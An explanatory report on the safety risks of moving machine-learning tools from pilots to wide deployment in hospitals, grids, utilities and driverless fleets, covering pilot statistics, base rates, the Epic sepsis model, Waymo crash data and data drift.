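# Safety risks of scaling up machine learning in safety-critical organisations and infrastructure

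## How safety-critical organisations manage hazards, and what machine learning changes

Machine learning is a way of making software by fitting a model to examples instead of writing out its rules by hand. Hospitals, electricity companies, offshore operators and transport fleets use it to predict, classify, advise and sometimes control. A new tool often starts with a pilot, which is a short trial at a few sites, usually with extra staff attention. If the results look good, the organisation may move to wide deployment, which is routine use across most or all of its sites, shifts or vehicles. More people can then benefit from the tool, but more can also be harmed by its errors, and some hazards appear only at that scale.

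*Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), by an American expert committee of the National Academies, calls a system safety-critical if its failure or malfunction can harm its users, the public or the environment. A safety-critical organisation runs such systems as part of its ordinary work. Critical infrastructure is a different but overlapping category. *The AI Safety Paradox* (Coldicutt, Anyamele and colleagues, 2026), a literature review for the engineering-safety charity Lloyd's Register Foundation, uses the term for the physical or digital systems that a country's security and its people's welfare depend on, such as electricity grids, transport and water supply. A water company belongs to both categories, whereas a small chemical plant may endanger its neighbours without providing them an essential service.

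Machine learning tools can cause harm without controlling any machinery, because people act on their outputs. On an offshore platform, a model scans photographs of pipework and marks patches that look like corrosion, so that inspectors know where to go first. A missed patch can become a gas leak. In a grid control room, a model predicts electricity demand for the coming hours from weather, the calendar and recent consumption, and operators schedule power stations accordingly. A poor forecast can leave the grid short of reserve. In a screening programme, a model scores each X-ray image for suspected cancer, and the clinic refers patients with high scores for further examination. A low score for a patient with cancer can delay the diagnosis.

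### How far adoption has gone

According to recent accounts, such tools are past the experimental stage in several sectors. Coldicutt and colleagues describe AI as widely deployed in critical infrastructure for tasks such as fault detection and predictive maintenance (servicing equipment when data suggest that a fault is developing). Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky regard AI as becoming essential to managing the American energy grid and keeping transport safe (*Load-Bearing*, Carnegie Endowment, 2026). US Energy Department officials use it to find weak points in the grid and to model how critical systems depend on one another, according to Federal News Network (*Energy Department leans on AI to harden the grid, military installations*, 2026). Progress is uneven, however. The National Academies committee judged machine learning already indispensable in the car industry, but found that general-purpose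 robots had seen only limited production use in factories.

These descriptions do not include counts, so "widely deployed" could mean a single forecasting tool in one control room or a model attached to every pump, and the difference matters a good deal for safety.

Another recurring complaint is that adoption has moved faster than safeguards. Lee (2026) makes this complaint about the monitoring of industrial systems in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, but Lee runs Dragos, an industrial security company, and so has a commercial interest in the conclusion. Drawing on 333 sources, Coldicutt and colleagues similarly conclude that pressure to deploy untested technology quickly can displace both governance and assurance (the work of showing that a system is safe enough to use). They describe a "paradox" in which measurable safety improvements often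 come with new harms, which may be slower to appear, harder to count or borne by other people. For example, robots can prevent injuries to workers in heavy industry, but studies in China and the United States link exposure to robots with poorer mental health.

The review is more a broad survey than a test of that claim. Its literature search was limited to 20 days and included newsletters and social media posts alongside peer-reviewed research. Much of it concerns general-purpose systems such as chatbots, and its two infrastructure case studies cover self-driving vehicles and finance, so it is only indirectly relevant to a corrosion detector. It also acknowledges that engineered systems face much closer scrutiny than consumer software.

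### Hazards, risk and barriers

A hazard is a system state that can lead to harm under certain conditions. A pipe wall too thin for the pressure inside it is a hazard even if the pipe never bursts. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) uses a stricter definition from the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson, in which a hazard will lead to a loss under worst-case surrounding conditions. This definition separates the system's state from its surroundings because designers cannot control the weather or the behaviour of every passer-by, but they can often keep the system out of the dangerous state.

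Risk combines how often harm occurs with how severe it is. No system has zero risk, so the National Academies committee treats safety as reducing risk below the level that society tolerates for a given use. That level can be very low. The fatality risk for commercial jets in 2022 was 0.11 per million flights, so a person who flew every day could expect to go about 25,000 years before a fatal accident.

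Organisations lower risk with safety barriers, which are technical devices or human tasks meant to prevent an accident or limit its harm. Engineers often draw these as a bow tie. The knot is the moment when control is lost, such as when gas escapes from a pipe. Causes such as corrosion or a dropped load are on the left, with lines running from them to the knot. Preventive barriers, such as protective coating, inspection and timely repair, sit across those lines. Other lines run from the knot to the possible consequences on the right, including fire and injury, and gas detectors, shutdown valves and evacuation sit across these. A corrosion model belongs on the left, as part of the inspection barrier. If an inspector confirms or overrides the model's findings, that human check is also a barrier.

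The number of barriers in such a diagram is reassuring only to the extent that they fail independently. Leveson (2020), in *Safety III*, explains that nuclear engineers obtain very low calculated accident probabilities by assuming that disturbances, protection systems and physical barriers fail independently. If three barriers each fail once in a hundred demands, all three fail together once in a million demands if they are independent, but possibly as often as once in a hundred if one fault can disable them all. Engineers use the term common-cause failure when one shared fault or event makes several supposedly separate units fail. A company that used the same model to choose which pipes to inspect and to decide how soon to repair them would have less protection than two independent barriers provide, because one error in the model could weaken both.

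### Reliable parts, unsafe systems

Leveson argues in much of her work that a system can be unsafe even when each part works reliably, because the way the parts interact can be dangerous. A standard example is the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, an American spacecraft, which Thomas (2015) uses in teaching slides. As the lander's legs unfolded during the descent, sensors on them sent a momentary signal, and the software responded by shutting down the engines, as its requirements specified. The craft fell and hit the surface at about 80 kilometres an hour, although every component had performed as designed.

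Leveson writes that high reliability is "neither necessary nor sufficient for safety", which Dobbe takes as a first lesson for AI. The first point, that it is not necessary, is easier to overlook. A corrosion detector that often fails to classify blurred photographs and refers them to an inspector is unreliable, but it may be quite safe as long as inspectors are available. One that always returns a confident answer is more reliable in the narrow sense, but could be much more dangerous.

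Extra safety features can also cause accidents. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, describe the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan, where in 1966 a piece of zirconium added for safety broke loose and blocked the coolant, melting part of the core. The sociologist Charles Perrow had used cases like this to argue that accidents are inevitable in systems where parts interact in ways nobody can foresee (interactive complexity) and trouble in one part spreads quickly to others (tight coupling). Dulac and colleagues agree that these properties make systems prone to accidents, but they think Perrow's conclusion is too pessimistic because he considered only redundancy as a remedy. Designers can also simplify a system or loosen its coupling. Air traffic control loosens coupling by dividing the sky into sectors with limited, carefully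 managed handovers.

How far this undermines the bow tie is disputed. Leveson, in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, counts it among tools whose assumptions about accidents are "no longer complete". Leveson is the chief proponent of a rival method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis, which is used to find unsafe interactions as well as broken parts, but the criticism still seems right for machine learning. A bow tie usefully shows where a tool sits among the barriers, but it does not readily show that the tool has changed how the people at the next barrier behave. If radiologists begin to skim every image that the model gives a low score, the screening programme becomes less safe even though the model's accuracy stays the same. This is over-reliance, which means accepting a tool's output, or its lack of an alert, when the available evidence should have led the person to doubt it.

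### What is different about a learned model

Conventional control software follows rules that somebody wrote. An engineer may require a valve to close whenever pressure passes 80 bar, and a tester can check the program against that requirement. The requirement may be wrong, as it was for the Mars lander, but people can argue about it because it is written down.

To build a model that detects corrosion, developers collect labelled photographs rather than writing down what corrosion looks like. A training procedure then adjusts millions or billions of numbers inside the model to reduce its errors on those photographs. The National Academies committee concludes that the data are in effect the specification, and that it will "always be incomplete", because no one can gather every possible input. For inputs between known examples, safety depends on an assumption of smoothness, meaning that an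 input between two known cases should get an answer between their two answers. For inputs beyond the range of the examples, developers cannot rely even on that assumption. Any judgement of a model's safety therefore depends heavily on its validated conditions, which are the equipment, population, environment and tasks for which someone has shown how well it performs.

Training creates two further problems. It normally minimises average error, so it can make a model more accurate on common cases but less accurate on rare ones, which are often the cases that matter in safety work. A model can also learn to rely on details that only happen to accompany the right answer in its training data. Researchers found that one system for telling bears from dogs relied on snow in the background. One remedy is a second program that warns when conditions have moved outside the validated range, but if that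 program is also a learned model, it will make errors too.

These error rates are far higher than the usual standards allow. The committee compares a 5 percent error rate on ImageNet, a well-known image-recognition test, with the failure rate required of critical subsystems, which is below one in a billion. The comparison is loose because the ImageNet figure is the share of images labelled wrongly, while functional-safety standards for continuously running equipment use dangerous failures per hour. The best models have also since brought the ImageNet figure below 3 percent. Still, no plausible correction would close the gap. The committee's answer is to design the surrounding system on the expectation that the model will be wrong, for example by slowing a vehicle down when it cannot identify an object ahead.

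A learned classifier usually produces a score, and somebody has to choose the decision threshold, the score above which the output triggers an alarm, referral or action. In an invented example, a clinic screens 10,000 patients, 60 of whom have cancer. With a low threshold, it might refer 1,000 people and find 54 of the cancers. Raising the threshold on the same model might cut referrals to 400 and find 48, which spares 594 healthy people a referral but misses six more cancers. Which threshold is better depends on how harmful the extra referrals are and whether the clinic has staff to handle them. A demand forecast has no such threshold, but operators face a similar trade-off when they choose how much reserve to hold above the predicted figure.

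Established safety methods could handle much of what machine learning changes, if people applied them. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, observe that developers of machine-learning products seldom analyse hazards before harm occurs. Crises are harder to manage. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, argue that AI systems designed for uncertainty that can be modelled statistically struggle with cascading failures, in which one breakdown triggers the next and the assumptions made in training no longer hold.

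### From pilot to wide deployment

A tool's hazard profile is the set of hazards it brings, with their likelihood, severity and dependence on one another. It belongs to the tool in its setting, so it can change while the software stays exactly the same. The usual contrast looks like this:

| | Pilot | Wide deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Number of sites | One or a few | Most or all, including many that had no part in the trial |
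| Range of conditions | Familiar equipment and population, perhaps a single season | Older equipment, other populations, night shifts, bad weather |
| Staff attention | Developers and keen users watch the output | Staff fit the tool around their other work |
| Integration | Output appears beside the existing process | Output feeds alarms, schedules and other software |
| Ownership | One project team, with the supplier close at hand | Operations, IT, purchasing and the supplier each hold a part |
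| Ease of stopping | Staff carry on as before | Staff need a working alternative, kept ready |

Using a model at more sites and for longer also brings data drift, a change over time or between sites in the data the model receives or in what those data mean. Integration tightens the coupling that worried Perrow, though this is less visible. When a demand forecast is one of several sources the control room considers, a bad forecast leads only to a disagreement among staff. Once it also sets reserve purchases and maintenance dates, the same error affects all of these decisions before anyone has discussed it.

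The early American missile programme suggests that clear ownership of safety matters. To save time, the Air Force built its Atlas missiles and their launch facilities while tests and crew training were still under way. As Leveson recounts in *Safety III*, every designer, manager and engineer was responsible for safety but nobody had it as a specific job, and problems at the interfaces between parts went unnoticed until too late. Within 18 months of the 71 Atlas F missiles entering service, four had blown up in their silos during testing. Repairing the whole fleet would have cost so much that the government retired it after less than two years, instead of the ten or more it had planned. A screening tool is very different from a missile, but in both cases a flaw that is cheap to fix in a few units can be ruinously expensive to fix in all of them.

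Safety-critical industries probably differ most in whether they can stop. A nuclear plant can shut down to a safe state, but Leveson points out that aviation usually has no such state, and a hospital or a grid cannot simply halt either. Each needs a fallback, a way of working when the machine learning tool is wrong, withdrawn or unavailable. During a pilot, the fallback is the normal routine. Years later, that routine may no longer be possible because the inspectors have retired or the clinic has too few radiologists to read every image. Pendleton and colleagues make the same point about infrastructure as a whole, arguing that as AI displaces human labour, fewer people can step in and reversing course may become prohibitively expensive. This is the main argument for staged expansion, in which an organisation expands a deployment in steps, taking each one only after meeting stated evidence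 requirements and while it can still afford to go back.

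## What a pilot can and cannot show about safety

An organisation that expands a deployment in steps needs evidence at each step, and the first usually comes from a pilot. A well-run pilot can show whether a tool works with the organisation's equipment, which errors it makes regularly and what staff do with its output. It provides much weaker evidence about rare failures, because they are unlikely to occur at a few sites over a few months.

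### Exposure and the rule of three

Exposure is the amount of opportunity an event has had to occur. It is measured in miles for vehicles, images for a screening programme, and site-years for equipment that runs all the time. (Three hospitals that each use a tool for a year accumulate three site-years.) Raw counts mislead without it. For example, a growing fleet can have more crashes while its crash rate falls, as the American robotaxi company Waymo explains on its safety page.

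Even if a pilot produces no failures, the true failure rate could still be well above zero. If each of n independent trials has a probability p of failure, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)^n. The 95 percent upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5 percent, since any higher rate would produce no failures less than one time in twenty. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 1,000 scans without a failure, a hospital can be fairly confident that the true rate is below 3 in 1,000, but not that it is much lower.

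The same rule works for events spread over time, with exposure in place of n. The table shows what an organisation should expect in a single year from a hazard that occurs on average once per 50 site-years at each site that uses a certain tool.

| Sites using the tool | Expected events in a year | Chance of seeing none |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.06 | 94% |
| 50 | 1 | 37% |
| 150 | 3 | 5% |
| 500 | 10 | Less than 0.01% |

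A one-year pilot at three sites would almost certainly miss the hazard, but the same tool deployed at 500 sites would produce it about ten times a year. A pilot with no events also does not rule out a much higher rate. Its upper bound is 3 events in 3 site-years, or one per site per year, which would mean 500 events a year at 500 sites. To bring the bound down to the true rate, the organisation would need 150 site-years without an event.

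Even these figures overstate what a pilot can show. They assume that trials are independent, but 36 sites that run a tool for one month in July also accumulate three site-years, without testing it in icy conditions. They also assume that somebody notices every failure. If staff notice only half, the bound doubles, and silent errors such as a missed tumour may take years to be discovered.

Victor, Kusano and colleagues, in *Safety performance of the Waymo rider-only automated driving system*, found no reported injuries in Waymo's first million miles with nobody behind the wheel. By the rule of three, the true rate could still have been as high as 3 injury crashes per million miles. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, in *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data*, later used a human benchmark of 2.80, so cars exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have had about a 6 percent chance of the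 same clean record. By 7.14 million miles, the fleet's rate was 0.41 per million, or roughly three injury crashes where human drivers would have had twenty, a difference that luck could no longer plausibly explain.

*Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared driverless cars from Waymo and Cruise with Uber drivers in San Francisco, using data up to August 2023. Waymo's crash rate was lower than the Uber drivers' and Cruise's was higher, but the samples were too small to support a conclusion about safety either way.

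### The miles needed to bound a death rate

Deaths are much rarer than injuries, so testing for them takes far more driving. The best-known account of the problem is *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study by Kalra and Paddock for RAND, an American research institute. Americans drove nearly 3 trillion miles a year at the time, and in 2013 they suffered 2.3 million reported injuries and 32,719 deaths on the road, or 77 injuries and 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by each rate gives the distance that a driverless fleet must cover without a single such event to show, with 95 percent confidence, that its rate is no higher. The distance is about 4 million miles for injuries. For deaths it is 275 million miles, the figure that *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports from the RAND study. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take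 twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

The calculation assumes no deaths. After one death, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles, even if the car was blameless. The calculation also uses the lowest useful target, matching the average driver, and proving a modest improvement takes much longer. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) reports that RAND put the distance for a 20 percent improvement at 5 billion miles. It criticises RAND and two companies with similar estimates for relying on the bell curve, which is inaccurate when crashes are few, and proposes an alternative for fleets with zero to ten fatal crashes. This criticism applies to the estimates in the billions, but not to the 275 million figure, which comes from the binomial distribution and handles small counts correctly.

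Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It says this is still too few to test for a difference in deaths in the cities where it operates. Those miles also come from many versions of the software and hardware, which the company pools because splitting them would weaken the statistics. Pooling is common in vehicle-safety research, but it means the result is an average over several years of changing cars. To get the same assurance about only its latest version, a company would have to start counting again, and most versions are not in use long enough to accumulate the miles needed.

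Trial operation alone cannot show, before wide deployment, that a system is safe if its failures are rare. Developers also have to rely on other evidence, such as simulation, hazard analysis and tests of particular dangerous situations, and they have to keep measuring safety after deployment.

### Why pilot sites are unlike the rest

Running a pilot for longer, or at more sites of the same kind, would not fix every weakness, because organisations rarely choose pilot sites at random. They tend to pick sites with good data connections, willing managers and manageable risks. This is sensible for a first trial, but it makes the results a poor guide to safety at other sites.

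*Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues) describes an analysis of where one driverless fleet drove in San Francisco. During early testing, the chosen areas had a lower crash rate among human drivers than the county as a whole. After the commercial launch, the fleet spent more time in dense districts, and the human crash rate for its mix of streets was more than 30 percent above the county's. A planner who applied the test-phase crash rate to the commercial service would therefore have expected too few crashes. It would also have been too harsh to judge the commercial service against the county average.

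People also behave differently during a trial. Staff know that somebody will ask them about every odd result, so they catch errors that would later slip through. The pilot therefore records more model errors than routine use would, and fewer injuries from them. Observation can also make people perform worse. In the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), the proceedings of a series of workshops, Tara Behrend of Michigan State University describes students on an AI-based surgical training system who were so afraid of having their mistakes recorded that they performed unnaturally. In the same proceedings, David Bates of Harvard worries that people will later oversee a tool less closely because it has become more accurate.

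A pilot also cannot test combinations of equipment that none of its sites have. A water company with six makes of pump, four types of sensor, three control systems and two operating modes would have 144 possible combinations. If each of three pilot sites has one set of hardware and runs in both modes, the pilot covers six of them. Many of the other 138 will be harmless, but the pilot cannot show which ones are not. Missy Cummings of George Mason University gave a real example at the National Academies workshop. Cruise expanded in San Francisco without training its cars sufficiently on articulated buses, which have a joint in the middle. One of its cars ran into the back of such a bus in 2023.

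A program that warns of unfamiliar inputs does not fully close this gap, because developers can test it only on unusual inputs they already know about. The National Academies committee on safety-critical machine learning notes that the resulting error estimate is valid only if those inputs are representative of future unusual ones, which nobody can check before deployment.

### False alarms in a lower-risk population

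A tool can also perform differently in wide deployment because the base rate, the proportion of cases in which the problem is present, changes. Pilots often concentrate on a high-risk group, where a tool has the most to offer, so the base rate falls when the organisation extends the tool to everybody. A much smaller share of its alarms will then be true, even if the model is just as good at telling problems from non-problems.

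Suppose a model uses vibration to detect worn bearings in pumps. It raises an alarm for 90 percent of pumps with worn bearings and 10 percent of pumps with sound ones. A company first tries it on its oldest pumps, 20 percent of which have worn bearings, and later on all its pumps, 1 percent of which do.

| Per 1,000 pumps | Oldest pumps | All pumps |
|---|---|---|
| Worn bearings | 200 | 10 |
| True alarms | 180 | 9 |
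| False alarms | 80 | 99 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 69% | 8% |

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, gives the same answer directly. The probability that a pump with an alarm has a worn bearing is the rate of true alarms divided by the rate of all alarms. For the oldest pumps, this is (0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8), or 0.69. With a base rate of 0.01 instead of 0.2, it is 0.08.

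Engineers who found a fault on two of every three visits during the pilot will now find one on every twelfth visit. If the company raised the decision threshold so that the model caught 60 percent of worn bearings and flagged only 1 percent of sound pumps, 38 percent of alarms would be correct, but the model would miss four worn bearings per thousand pumps instead of one. Actual results could be worse than these figures, because faults in the oldest pumps are probably more advanced and easier to detect than those in newer pumps.

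A tool can be safe even when most of its alarms are false. Breast-screening programmes accept that most of the women they recall are healthy, because a second examination does little harm compared with a missed cancer and they have the staff to do it. The danger comes when an organisation plans its staffing around the share of false alarms in the pilot.

### The Epic sepsis model

The standard cautionary example of moving from a developer's figures to general use is a sepsis model from Epic, the largest American supplier of electronic health records. The model uses a patient's record to score their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which every hour of delay in treatment can matter. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it before outsiders had published a large test of it.

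Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, ran that test at the University of Michigan's hospital. They compared the scores with what later happened in 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis developed in 2,552 of the stays, or 7 percent. Their main measure was the area under the curve, the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with the condition higher than one without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The value at Michigan was 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's own documents.

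At a threshold within the range that Epic recommended, the model would have raised an alert in 18 percent of all stays and still missed two thirds of the sepsis cases. About one alert in eight was for a patient who had sepsis. The model picked out only 183 patients whom clinicians had not treated with antibiotics in good time, 7 percent of all those with sepsis. This figure may be more informative, because clinicians already recognise many cases unaided. The base rate of sepsis explains some of the false alarms but not the missed cases, which occurred because the model separated sick from healthy patients much less well than its developer had reported.

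The Michigan result came from one academic hospital. Lyons and colleagues (2023) examined nine hospitals in a single network and found values from 0.55 to 0.73, so results like Michigan's occur elsewhere, but performance varies by hospital. Kamran and colleagues (2024) tested whether the model was mostly picking up signs that doctors had already acted. When they excluded scores from after treatment had begun, performance fell to roughly chance.

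By contrast, Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) ran a randomised trial in an emergency department, where the hospital sent alerts from the same model to doctors and pharmacists for half of the patients. Patients in the alert group received antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours for the others. Evidently, a weak predictor can still help if someone is ready to act on it. Epic overhauled the model in 2022. According to the health news site STAT, the company changed its definition of when sepsis begins, made the model less dependent on doctors' antibiotic orders and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients first. The Michigan figures therefore describe the first version and are best read as a historical example of what can happen when hundreds of hospitals adopt a tool based on its developer's figures.

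### What a large screening programme revealed

A large deployment reveals rare hazards sooner than a pilot because it accumulates operating time faster. At 500 sites, the hazard in the first table would appear within about five weeks on average. Real benefits that are too small for a pilot to detect also become visible.

Breast screening is a good example, because cancers are rare among women without symptoms. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, by Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, reports on PRAIM, a study within the German screening programme from July 2021 to February 2023. It covered 463,094 women at 12 sites, with 119 radiologists and X-ray machines from five manufacturers. Two radiologists read every set of images, as usual, and could choose to use an AI viewer. The viewer tagged the least suspicious examinations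 as normal and displayed an alert when a radiologist had judged an examination normal but the model rated it highly suspicious. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of these alerts, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses.

In PRAIM, the detection rate was 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without, an increase of 17.6 percent (95 percent confidence interval 5.7 to 30.8). The share of women recalled for further tests hardly differed, at 37.4 per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without. By a conventional calculation, a study needs almost 100,000 women in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of one cancer per 1,000 at these rates. A pilot with 5,000 women in each group would find, on average, about 34 cancers with AI and 29 without, a difference that could easily arise by chance. Even PRAIM was too small to establish a gain in some subgroups. Among women in their fifties,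 the estimated gain was 12 percent, but the interval ran from a 4 percent loss to a 31 percent gain.

The study's size did not make its two groups comparable, however, because women were not randomly assigned to AI or ordinary reading. Radiologists chose for each examination, and some preferred to read images tagged as normal in the AI viewer and harder ones in their usual software. Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this by weighting the groups, which changed the results considerably. Before weighting, the detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0, and the AI group had more recalls rather than the slightly fewer found after weighting. Reassuringly, a placebo analysis designed to reveal any remaining bias found almost none, and MASAI, a randomised Swedish trial of a different system, found a similar rise in detection, along with a small increase in recalls.

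The benefit of the extra detections is less certain. They included about 0.6 cases of ductal carcinoma in situ per 1,000 women, an early form of cancer that sometimes never becomes dangerous. The increase in invasive cancers alone was small enough to be due to chance. The real test is whether fewer women develop cancer between screening rounds. That requires two to three years of follow-up, which the published results do not include. Several members of the team work for Vara, the company that makes the software. The team acknowledges that the data come from a learning phase and that results may change as radiologists grow used to the tool. Results may also change with the equipment, since an update to the X-ray machines can make a model's decision threshold unsuitable.

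### Waymo's crash record

Driverless cars now have by far the largest published safety record of any machine learning system that controls heavy machinery in public. The latest journal paper in Waymo's own series, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covers 56.7 million miles and divides crashes into eleven types. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. A smaller fleet could not have shown this with any confidence. Waymo's running totals, based on the same method, have since reached 271.3 million miles. They show 0.67 injury crashes per million miles against a human benchmark of 3.77, a reduction of 82 percent. Rear-end collisions account for about half of the remaining injury crashes.

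Waymo employees wrote the paper, so it is valuable to have an outside check from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that American insurers fund. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion human miles in the same urban areas. During those years operators had to report even a scrape, whereas people leave about half of all crashes unreported. The researchers therefore read every crash description and counted only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. On that basis, Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06, a 68 percent lower rate for Waymo (confidence interval 60 to 75 percent). Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91 percent less often.

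The average hides wide differences between cities. The reduction was 76 percent in Phoenix but 35 percent in San Francisco, and in Austin Waymo's rate was slightly higher than the human one. Austin is in effect a pilot inside a large deployment, because its figure is based on only two crashes, which would fit any true rate from about 0.4 to 13 per million miles. Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to new cities or other companies. They excluded freeways, where Waymo did not yet drive without a human. Their human benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, so beating it shows an improvement on present-day traffic but not necessarily on a sober, attentive driver.

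Empty cars also complicate injury comparisons, because about half of the Waymo cars in these crashes had no one inside to injure. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) used federal reports from all operators to measure the effect. Above a common severity threshold, someone was hurt in 28 percent of crashes involving driverless cars and 66 percent of those involving human drivers. Counting only occupied driverless cars raised the first figure to 44 percent, so empty vehicles account for about 42 percent of the gap. Waymo replies that airbags inflate whether or not anyone is on board, and that crashes with an airbag deployment are also down by 82 percent. That answers the concern well for the overall record, but not for claims about how severe each crash is.

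In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 post to a mailing list for safety engineers, the automated-vehicle safety specialist Philip Koopman argues more broadly that a good net crash rate can coexist with "risk hot-spots", such as negligent driving in particular situations or a transfer of risk from one group of people to another. More miles of driving can resolve part of this concern. In the insurance institute's data, Waymo's crash rate with cyclists was 19 percent above the human rate, but this was based on only three crashes, so the true figure could have been far lower or more than three times as high. Waymo's larger data set has 9 injury crashes with cyclists where the benchmark predicts 65. But averages will not reveal every fault that a whole fleet shares, and Waymo has had to recall its software despite this record.

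Other operators' safety remains largely unknown, because American rules require them to report crashes but not miles driven. Jang worked around this by comparing the mix of crash types instead of crash rates, and found that single-vehicle crashes and crashes in which one car turns across another's path make up a smaller share of crashes for driverless cars. Such a comparison cannot show whether a company's cars crash more or less often than people do. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) points out that even with mileage data, a fair comparison requires the crashes and miles to match in geography, road type and operating conditions.

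Wide deployment produces strong evidence only if somebody collects it in a usable form, and collection is already falling behind. Teoh and colleagues had to reduce 1,692 federal records to 977 separate incidents and then read the descriptions by hand. They call this method unsustainable as fleets grow. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, accepts in the institute's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the cars are safer than human drivers on a limited scale, but says the present data system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously.

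## How data drift degrades a deployed model

Safety evidence goes out of date because conditions change after an organisation tests a model. For example, a supplier might replace a sensor, or households on one side of a city might install solar panels. Such data drift can increase a model's errors without any fault in the software, and organisations often discover it late.

### What can change

A classifier uses inputs x, such as a pump's vibration readings, to predict the true outcome y, such as whether the pump's bearing is worn. Drift can affect any of three probabilities: P(x), how often each pattern of inputs occurs; P(y), the base rate of the outcome; and P(y given x), the chance of the outcome when the inputs show a particular pattern. A trained classifier is in effect an estimate of P(y given x).

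A change in P(x) is a covariate shift. Suppose a water company uses a model to predict burst pipes, then takes over a neighbouring district with much older pipes. An iron pipe of a given age is as likely to burst as before, but the model now receives data on many more old pipes. Its accuracy may hold up if the training data included plenty of them, but will probably fall otherwise. *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* describes the same problem in hospitals, where a test result that was rare in the training data can become common.

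A change in P(y) is called a prior probability shift. After a company overhauls its pumps, fewer bearings are worn, but a worn bearing vibrates as it did before. By Bayes' rule, P(y given x) = P(x given y) × P(y) / P(x), so a bearing with the same vibration is now less likely to be worn. The same effect made most alarms false in the earlier example, when the company extended its model from the oldest pumps to all of them.

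In concept drift, the relationship between the inputs and the outcome changes. Suppose a grid operator's model has learned how much electricity a town draws from the grid at noon on a mild, sunny weekday. Once many of the town's houses have solar panels, the town draws much less at the same hour in the same weather. An operator who checks only the weather and calendar data will see nothing unusual.

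A single event often causes more than one of these kinds of drift. A worn pressure sensor that reads 3 percent too high changes P(x) and also changes what a reading of 80 bar means. *An Overview of the Prospects and Challenges of Using Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a review of small local grids, lists sensor wear, damaged infrastructure, recalibration and replacement equipment among the causes of drift. It reserves "data drift" for changes in the data's distribution and treats concept drift separately. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* uses the term for all these kinds of drift, which is more practical because staff who notice a problem rarely know at first which kind they have.

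### Changes over time and differences between sites

*Considering the missing science of retraining and maintenance in medical artificial intelligence* distinguishes temporal drift, which occurs over time, from setting drift, which occurs when a model is used at a new site. The two are mathematically the same, but the organisation has to check for them at different times. Setting drift is present from the first day, so testing the model on the new site's past data can reveal it before anyone relies on the tool. Acceptance tests cannot detect temporal drift because it develops later.

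*A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* gives an example of setting drift. Researchers used data from hospital patients to develop a model for diagnosing deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot usually in the leg. When others tried it on general practitioners' patients, it had lower sensitivity (the share of people with the condition it correctly identifies) and lower specificity (the share of people without the condition it correctly rules out). The condition's prevalence differed between the two groups, but that alone would not have changed either measure, so the patients must have differed in other ways too, perhaps because general practitioners see clots at an earlier stage.

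### How quickly models degrade

Deployed models commonly degrade over time. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* cites a study of 32 datasets from four industries, which found that 91 percent of models got worse as they aged. That figure includes small losses in performance as well as dangerous ones. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) reviews medical cases, including five models that predict the risk of heart surgery in the United Kingdom. Researchers found strong evidence that the performance of these models declined between 2012 and 2019.

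*AI Gone Astray* (Yang, Karstens and colleagues, 2022) used public hospital records to build replicas of two companies' sepsis models, including Epic's. In one of the steepest falls on record, the area under the curve of one network that used Epic's inputs dropped over a decade from 0.729 to 0.525, which is little better than guessing. However, only some of the replicas deteriorated, and the products that hospitals bought may perform differently.

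*Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) examines a model that the US Veterans Health Administration uses to score more than 5 million patients for their risk of dying or entering hospital within 90 days. Kolla and colleagues applied the original model to each year's records from 2016 onwards and found no significant drift in any measure up to 2018. But between the 2016 and 2020 scores, the share of high-risk patients who died or entered hospital fell from 18.3 to 14.3 percent. They estimated that this resulted in 18,288 additional false positives.

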